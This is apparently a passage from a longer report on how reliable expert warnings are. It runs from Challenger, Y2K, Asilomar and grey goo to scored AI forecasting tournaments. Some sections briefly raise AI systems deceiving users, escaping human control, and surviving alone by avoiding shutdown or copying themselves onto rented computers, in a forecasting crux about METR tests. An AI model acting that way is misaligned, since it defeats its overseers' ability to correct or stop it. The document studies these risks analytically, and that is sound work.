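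The researchers expected more from their field than the public did, especially in medicine and in cleaning up the environment. Scheufele, a communication scholar, explained that they were saying "the research hasn't been done", not that there were problems. Someone who makes a new particle knows that nobody has tested what it does in a lung, but the public may assume that it has been tested. Scheufele and colleagues also note that scientists and policymakers had been debating the lack of safety research for years with little press coverage, so the researchers may have been repeating what they heard at work.

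Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007) had found in *Risks and nanotechnology* that the Swiss public was more concerned than the experts, but they compared 375 lay people with only 46 experts, who weren't randomly sampled. The American survey is much stronger, though about 60% of the researchers invited didn't take part.

Later work gave the American researchers some support. In 2008 toxicologists found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. Nobody has linked nanomaterials to illness on anything like the scale of asbestos. But the researchers had said only that there might be a problem and that somebody should check, and they were right about that.

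### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, noticed another pattern when he studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles. The people who built the systems and measured their accuracy knew how many assumptions went into the published figures, and had doubts. Officials who relied on the missiles without building them had the fewest doubts, and people committed to a rival weapon had the most. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) concludes that it is an oversimplification to say confidence in a technology rises steadily with closeness to it.

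*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post by an academic reading group, gives Barry Goldwater as an example of someone at the far end of the graph. Goldwater preferred bombers and attacked the missiles' reliability when he ran for president in 1964. The post also objects, fairly, that the graph's horizontal axis measures distance in one part and loyalty in another, because Goldwater differed from the officials in his politics as well as in his distance from the missiles.

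Another example of the middle of the trough is the Boeing team that assessed damage to the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, before it broke up on its return to Earth. While the shuttle was in orbit, the engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam that had hit the wing. They didn't know the model's limitations, because other people had written it and the computer did the calculation for them.

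If the trough applies to AI, lab researchers should have more doubts than the companies that buy their models, and hostile outsiders should have the most. There would also be an innocent explanation for the warnings, which is that people who build something see its faults first. But MacKenzie's builders doubted that their product would work as well as its supporters claimed, whereas AI pessimists are unusually sure that AI will become extremely powerful and doubt that anyone can control it. The trough is some reason to believe their doubts about control, which resemble a missile engineer's doubts about accuracy. It doesn't support their confidence about AI's power, and might even count against it.

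In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's picture after interviewing and observing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to separate builders from users, because many groups contribute to a climate model and a scientist who writes the part about clouds may have to take the part about oceans on trust. She also disputed the assumption that builders are the best judges of what they build, because some of the modellers were less able to see their models' shortcomings than users with a background in weather observation.

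According to a passage in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), one such user told Lahsen that the modellers had a "fortress mentality" and let no outside ideas in. She also heard modellers joke about a button that would blow up a satellite whenever its data contradicted their results. Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, presented the joke as a sign that they had lost touch with reality. A reader replied that such jokes acknowledge uncertainty, since nobody would want the button unless the data could prove the model wrong. Outsiders can read jokes about AI doom in either of these ways.

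The blog had mocked climate scientists for suspecting the satellite measurements when these differed from the models on how fast the air high above the tropics was warming. Isaac Held, a leading climate modeller, replied in the comments that some of his colleagues oversell their work, others are too critical of it, and most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. Both sides were partly right, since later corrections to the measurements removed much of the difference, but the models still seem to show that layer warming too quickly.

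Lahsen warned against using her paper to attack modelers unfairly. In a comment on the blog Inkstain, she wrote that people in every field confuse their models with reality, and that modelers as a group know the danger well. Her findings show that builders can be too close to their work to notice a fault, but not that outsiders judge better. Agreement among everyone in a lab, whether on safety or on doom, is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who work separately.

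### Challenger

The best-known case of engineers worrying more than their managers is the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the two rubber rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He concluded that the managers exaggerated the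 shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy" (quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*), but he left open whether they were trying to impress outsiders or believed it themselves.

Some of the evidence for this gap is anecdotal. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman recalls asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a shuttle's main engine would fail on a flight. Two of the engineers estimated about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

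NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, with their crews. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986, so the flights weren't all alike, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make the managers' figure plausible.

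The engineers may also have been too optimistic. In 2011 NASA's safety analysts used what the agency had learned since the earlier missions to re-estimate their risk, putting it at about 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the 24 flights before Challenger, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing them all without a loss. Each safe landing looked like evidence that the managers were right, but the run of safe landings was due largely to luck.

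Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the familiar story of honest engineers and reckless managers is wrong. Engineers found damage to a booster's seals as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, decided the joint still had enough safety margin and recommended flying again. When worse damage appeared, they did the same. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation gradually start treating a departure from the design as normal, because each step is small, follows the rules and seems to have turned out well.

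Feynman had noticed the same reasoning. Gas had burned a third of the way through one ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the ring to burn, so the damage showed that something was happening that they didn't understand.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers were right, but the evidence they presented was weak. They argued that cold made the seals leak, but their own charts included a leak on a warm day. They were also asking NASA to distrust a joint they had repeatedly approved for flight. Vaughan's account makes the managers' decision easier to understand, though it doesn't make the estimate of 1 in 100,000 any better.

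Challenger is often cited as a reason to listen to AI engineers, and it is a good reason when they describe faults they have seen. Thiokol's engineers had burnt O-rings to examine and a physical explanation, and they were predicting a kind of failure that rockets had suffered before. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have no such basis. Vaughan's findings suggest a different worry, that engineers who see odd behaviour in one model after another, with no disaster, may get used to it and become too calm.

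### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Using Challenger to argue for heeding warnings invites the objection that most warnings come to nothing. Scott Alexander doubted that anyone had shown that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner came closer than most to testing the sceptics' case. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had presented as false alarms about health or the environment, and checked what scientists by then thought of each. Only four met their definition of a false alarm.

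A case counted only if regulators had acted against the supposed danger as a precaution and later evidence showed that they hadn't needed to. Many of the 88 cases didn't count because the danger was real, and others because scientists were still arguing about it. In some, people had raised an alarm but no government had acted on it. Others involved measures that reduced one risk and increased another, which is a different kind of mistake.

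Swine flu is the most dramatic of the four genuine false alarms. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain, and the US government, fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and several hundred people developed a paralysing nerve disorder that doctors linked to the vaccine. The second case is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. It caused bladder tumours in rats, but later research found that the process responsible doesn't apply to humans. The other two are the restrictions on irradiated food and the precautions taken in case a fungus that destroyed part of the American maize crop in 1970 returned the next year.

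The study can't show what share of warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner began with a list of alleged false alarms instead of a list of warnings. Four of the 88 alleged false alarms, under 5%, were genuine. Suppose officials received 1,000 warnings over some decades and 700 of them were groundless. They would probably have ignored most of the 700, and critics of regulation would have had no reason to write about those. The critics' lists could then include only four genuine false alarms even though 70% of warnings were false.

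The first test causes a similar problem. If nobody acts on a warning and no harm follows, the warning was plainly false, because there were no precautions that could have prevented the harm. Hansen and Tickner exclude such cases because no regulator had made a mistake. That makes sense in a study of regulators, but a study of how reliable warnings are should include them. A critic can also object to excluding every dispute that scientists haven't settled. It is very hard to prove that a chemical never harms anyone, so a groundless fear can stay "unsettled" for decades.

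Hansen and Tickner both favour precaution, and the agency published their chapter in a series called *Late lessons from early warnings*, which mostly describes dangers that governments ignored for too long. This could have affected how they sorted doubtful cases. Still, the critics chose the 88 themselves, and if most of their examples don't hold up, nobody should repeat such a list without checking it. The study is a good response to people who cite famous false alarms, but it doesn't show how often warnings are false.

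Raising an alarm that proves false can still be the right decision. If the chance of a deadly flu pandemic in 1976 was one in ten, officials who prepared for it could expect to look foolish nine times out of ten. Hubinger is in the same position, since his own estimate makes it likely that people will remember him as an alarmist.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1975 became 75. On January 1, 2000, such programs would read the year as 00 and might treat it as 1900. A bank's computer could calculate a century of interest or reject every card as expired. Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, so nobody disputed that the fault existed. People disagreed about how many important systems had it and how far one failure would spread to other systems.

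Many of the loudest warnings came from inside the industry. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published the article *Doomsday 2000* in 1993. Ed Yourdon, a well-known American writer on software engineering, advised families to prepare for shortages and moved from New York to a small town in New Mexico. By most estimates, governments and companies spent more than $300 billion on repairs. Very little happened when the year 2000 arrived.

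The New Year would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much danger, so the quiet isn't evidence for either explanation. Better evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, and they too had few problems. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin used comparisons of this kind to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that waiting to fix whatever broke would often have been cheaper.

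This is a strong argument, but the comparison is imperfect. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM corrected their products for every customer, so a firm in Milan benefited from work that Americans had paid for. Countries that started late could copy repairs others had tested, and some of them depended less on computers.

Faults that slipped through also show that the underlying problem was real. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The ground system that processed pictures from American spy satellites failed for several hours. These failures were serious for the people involved but far smaller than the collapse Yourdon had prepared for.

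The engineers were right about the Y2K fault, but their more extreme predictions about its consequences were mostly wrong. They knew the code, but had to guess how banks, power companies and hospitals would cope when something broke. AI engineers are in a similar position when they move from describing how a model behaves to predicting what it would do to civilisation. In 2000, people coped better than the pessimists expected, but they had advantages that they may lack with AI, including a known deadline, a fault that anyone could test for, and machines that didn't adapt to the repairs.

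By early 1999 de Jager had seen how much of their Y2K repair work companies had finished, and he announced that they had avoided the worst. Yourdon stayed gloomy for most of that year. Both were experts with something to sell, but how they responded to the evidence matters more than their job titles. De Jager became less alarmed when the evidence improved, which gave people a reason to trust his earlier warnings.

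### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict safety rules.

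Half a century later, nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA, and millions of people with diabetes use insulin made with it. Some of the scientists came to see the episode as a false alarm. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the letter and later regretted it. Berg kept defending the meeting, partly because it persuaded the public that scientists could be trusted to regulate themselves.

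The safety rules alone can't explain the lack of outbreaks, because the US government relaxed them from the late 1970s and the feared harm still didn't happen. Biologists also tested the danger directly. British researchers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it survived poorly in the human gut. In the United States, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin gave mice bacteria engineered to carry the DNA of a mouse virus. The mice very rarely became infected, and the virus itself was far more dangerous than the engineered bacteria.

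By the definition used here, the specific fear of an accidental epidemic was probably a false alarm. Researchers lost only about seven months on some experiments, and they gained a way to test whether the fear was justified, because they could safely create a small version of the danger in a laboratory. AI researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, but they can't run a small version of the last step, in which a much more capable system escapes everyone's control.

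The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. During those years the Soviet Union was secretly building a large programme that used the new methods to make germs more dangerous. As far as anyone knows, it never used the results in a war. The biologists had concentrated on accidents, in which they were the experts, and paid less attention to deliberate misuse by a government. The AI researchers in the surveys do pay attention to misuse, which they rank above loss of control.

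### Self-replicating nanomachines

The fear that most resembles AI pessimism came from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology. He imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become nearly 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Given enough material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler warned that machines tougher than bacteria could spread through the living world and consume it, a scenario people called "grey goo".

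Drexler was an enthusiast who hoped the machines he feared would also cure diseases and end scarcity. Like today's AI lab leaders, he expected a technology to be extraordinarily dangerous because it would be so powerful. Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* brought the fear to a wide audience in 2000.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied in 2001 that the machines were impossible. He argued that chemical reactions need several atoms to move together in a very small space, and that a mechanical hand able to control them all would have fingers too thick to fit, which the atoms would also stick to. Drexler answered that he hadn't proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need a free-living replicator to manufacture things, so an accident of that kind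 was very unlikely, though someone might still build such a replicator on purpose.

Most researchers sided with Smalley, at least on the practical question. In Scheufele's survey, self-replicating robots were the danger people worried about least. According to a summary from the US National Science Foundation, about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers considered them a risk. The same researchers worried more than the public about pollution and health, so they weren't dismissing every criticism of their field.

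Four decades after Drexler's book, no one has built the machine he described. That counts against anyone who expected it soon and supports the researchers' doubts. But his warning was about what would happen after people built one, and that remains untested. The surveyed AI researchers doubt their own field's worst case less, so a person who trusts specialists to tell a serious danger from a fantastic one can't cite grey goo as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Part of AI's danger is also easier to examine, because the machines already exist.

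### Which warnings people remember

People tend to pick the case that supports the conclusion they want, so those who worry about AI cite Challenger and those who are not worried cite the Y2K bug. Both events are famous because they made good stories, which makes them a poor sample of past warnings.

Ignored warnings that come true are much better recorded than those that don't, because a disaster leads to an inquiry, which turns up the memos written beforehand. The shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and engineers worried about many of them. If somebody at another contractor had begged NASA not to fly because of a valve, and the valve had worked, hardly anyone would know about the warning today.

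Suppose engineers in some industry give 200 serious warnings, of which ten are correct, and their managers ignore half of the correct ones and half of the rest. That leads to five disasters and 95 cases where nothing happens. Historians study all five disasters but come across only one of the other 95 cases. Their books will then contain six ignored warnings, five of them correct, and a reader will conclude that ignored warnings are correct more than 80% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

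The remembered record can also make warnings look worse than they were. When managers act on a correct warning and prevent the accident, again nothing happens, and people may later mock the person who gave the warning. Failed predictions that the world will end stay famous because readers enjoy them, which is one reason Ben Landau-Taylor could collect so many. The two distortions don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of warning. Warnings about a particular part are remembered as better than they were, and predictions of general disaster as worse.

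Warnings can be worth checking even when most of them are wrong. In the invented industry, 95% of the 200 warnings are wrong, but if a check costs $1 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, checking them all would cost $200 million and prevent ten disasters that would have cost $10 billion in total. To decide whether to check, a manager needs to know how often such warnings are right, what a check costs and how much loss it would prevent. Famous cases don't provide these figures, which have to come from warnings and predictions that people wrote down before the outcome was known and scored afterwards, whether or not they became famous.

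## Scored forecasts: whether optimists or pessimists were more accurate

In a forecasting tournament, people state their probabilities in advance and the organisers later score every answer, not just the memorable ones. So far, people who expected fast AI progress have mostly been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. But nobody has a scored record on AI catastrophe, and researchers found no link between forecasters' accuracy on other questions and their beliefs about that risk.

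### How a forecast gets its score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 60% to another that happens, and 30% to one that doesn't. Her errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, so her score is the average, about 0.087. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

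Superforecasters, people with top records in past tournaments, do much better than that. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that they scored roughly 0.039 on a set of prediction-market questions, and the best AI system scored 0.059. A person would score 0.04 by giving an 80% probability to everything that happened and 20% to everything that didn't. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison with AI.

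The score rewards calibration and resolution, two skills that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains in its instructions to language models. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Resolution is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

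Brier scores are a poor way to compare forecasters who disagree about rare events. If there has been no catastrophe by 2036, Hubinger's 10% forecast will score 0.01 and a 0.1% forecast will score 0.000001, where 0 is a perfect score. Ordinary luck on a few other questions would hide that difference. To compare the two forecasters, we have to use questions that resolve sooner and assume that skill on those questions carries over.

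An "optimist" can be someone who expects AI to improve quickly or someone who expects the results to be good. Many AI pessimists are optimists in the first sense, because they fear AI precisely because they expect it to become very powerful soon. Musk expects the same speed but thinks the outcome will most likely be good. A test of how well a model solves mathematics problems can show who was right about speed, but Musk's and the pessimists' forecasts would get the same score.

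### Optimists and pessimists outside AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. Optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate, as were liberals and conservatives.

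The experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and were very confident. Foxes combined several explanations, noticed objections and changed their minds more readily, and they made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range predictions in their own subject.

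Tetlock's findings should worry anyone who predicts the end of the world from one principle about intelligence, or safety from the principle that machines only do what people tell them. But his experts mostly forecast elections, wars and economies, where assuming that little will change often works well. That assumption may work less well in AI, where computing power and investment have been multiplying.

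*The over-optimism among experts in assessment and forecasting* (2004), by the Austrian economist Gunther Tichy, draws on a large Austrian survey in which specialists judged possible innovations. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highest were more optimistic about it than those who knew it less well, and experts from business were more optimistic than those from universities. Tichy suggested that people deeply involved in a technology underestimate the obstacles to getting it into use. Most of his evidence compares the experts with one another, so it shows more clearly that their outlooks differed than which of them were right. If staff at AI labs have the same bias, their predicted dates for powerful AI, and for any disaster that depends on it, will be too early. We couldn't infer from this bias whether powerful AI will be dangerous.

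One correct bold forecast is poor evidence of good judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to show that people who correctly predict an extreme event are often worse forecasters overall. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a financial crash each year. A careful economist says 5% every year, and an alarmist says 80%. After a crash, journalists will celebrate the alarmist, but over many years his average Brier score would be about 0.61, compared with less than 0.05 for the economist (lower is better). The same caution applies to an AI researcher who is famous for one bold prediction, whether of a breakthrough or a failure.

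The belief that gloomy people see the world more accurately, which psychologists call depressive realism, comes from a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light. Mildly depressed students seemed to judge this more accurately, while the others overestimated their control. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues tried and failed to repeat the result with 248 people recruited online and 134 students. Depression made little difference among the students. In the online group, more depressed people overestimated their control more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The theory is therefore not a good reason to trust pessimists more, and judging control over a light is very different from forecasting the future of AI.

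### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest scored contest on the subject ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast risks up to 2100 and many smaller events whose outcomes would be known much sooner. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

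The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports long-run forecasts for the period to 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

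Few people changed their minds, despite months of discussion and financial incentives. Several participants later blamed the format, which required them to argue in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

The experts weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long been concerned with AI risk. A reader commenting on the announcement said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were also unusually open to odd conclusions. That is a guess, but also a reason not to treat the 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

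By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
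| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly closer, but neither group did well. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question and each group as one forecaster, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Someone who had answered 50% to all four questions would have beaten both. All four results also reflect the same broad improvement in language models, so they should count as closer to one big surprise than four separate ones.

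By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, with median forecasts of $4.50 a kilogram from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

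The experts therefore expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two fields had different experts, so the pattern doesn't come from one group's optimistic temperament, but it fits Tichy's finding that specialists expect more from their own field. Anyone who had learned from the climate questions to discount specialists' optimism would have made worse forecasts about AI.

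Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

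The institute's most important test for this subject compared each person's forecasting accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters should have given higher estimates if the pessimists understood the world better, and lower ones if the pessimists were confused. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In the tournament, superforecasters as a group gave low estimates of AI risk, but people who scored better weren't noticeably less worried. The tournament therefore doesn't prove that good forecasters reject AI risk. Skill and risk estimates could still be related. A person's score on a few dozen questions depends partly on luck, which makes any real correlation look weaker, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

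One early result did favour the sceptics. The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every kind of risk. Researchers use this measure because they can score it immediately instead of waiting until 2100. But it isn't yet clear that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at predicting disasters.

### Eight weeks of argument

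In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, to try to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. The project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants, who were all experts. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

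The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31 hours. At the start, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so severe that the economy or the population would stay very small for at least a million years.

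Even this small movement wasn't all due to the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. In the institute's example of a fairly good crux, someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

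One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, would find before 2030 that a system could survive on its own, for example by avoiding attempts to shut it down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A reader of the report complained that the condition was unclear. "Avoiding shutdown" might mean renting computers from several companies and copying itself onto them, or breaking into well-protected computers, which is much harder.

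The most useful news either side could think of would shrink the gap between them by only about 5%, so the disagreement must come mostly from something other than short-term expectations. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, which the sceptics thought was a poor way to predict anything. Neither approach will have been scored for accuracy by 2030.

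The two sides came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried participant 40%. So most of the sceptics thought the danger was real, but expected it to take longer and to stop short of extinction. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%.

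### Newer results

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions for 2025 that 421 people made in an online survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. The respondents are close to a sample of AI pessimists, though not of lab employees.

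| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
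| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of what the models could do. On the five tests, the pessimists were too cautious more often than too bold. They were much less accurate about how people would respond. Customers spent almost twice as much as the pessimists expected, and public concern was about a third of what they expected. Programmers similarly understood the Year 2000 bug but misjudged how society would cope with it.

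Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is decent calibration. For revenue, only 58% did, so many people were overconfident.

A few of the survey's questions were more directly about danger. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk from its models to "high", and it did. This result is more relevant to the pessimists' case than a mathematics score, but it is weaker evidence than a measured increase in what an attacker could do, because OpenAI rates its own models and a company can raise a rating as a precaution.

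People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate at forecasting AI test scores. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think high scores mean little outside the test, so the speed of progress on tests doesn't settle when AI will be able to do everything.

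The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Their early forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

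A reader's comment makes that result look less dramatic. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one AI from three to five. The experts were still wrong by almost five years, but on such a small test, a difference of a few problems can make a forecast look very good or very bad.

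In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

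The same survey shows that the superforecasters' views on AI's importance had changed more over nine months than the experts' had. At first, the most common view among the superforecasters was that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as the credit card, a technology of the decade. Nine months later, it was that AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity. About 70% of them also thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public.

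### Records of named forecasters

Surveys combine many people's answers, but the public mostly hears from a few famous individuals. Their records are harder to score because they seldom give probabilities, and because critics choose which of their predictions to repeat.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years after its start would arrive after about 27 to 34 months. This is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. However, the estimate comes from the scenario's own team, which has to decide how to count events that don't quite match, and it covers only the early part of the scenario.

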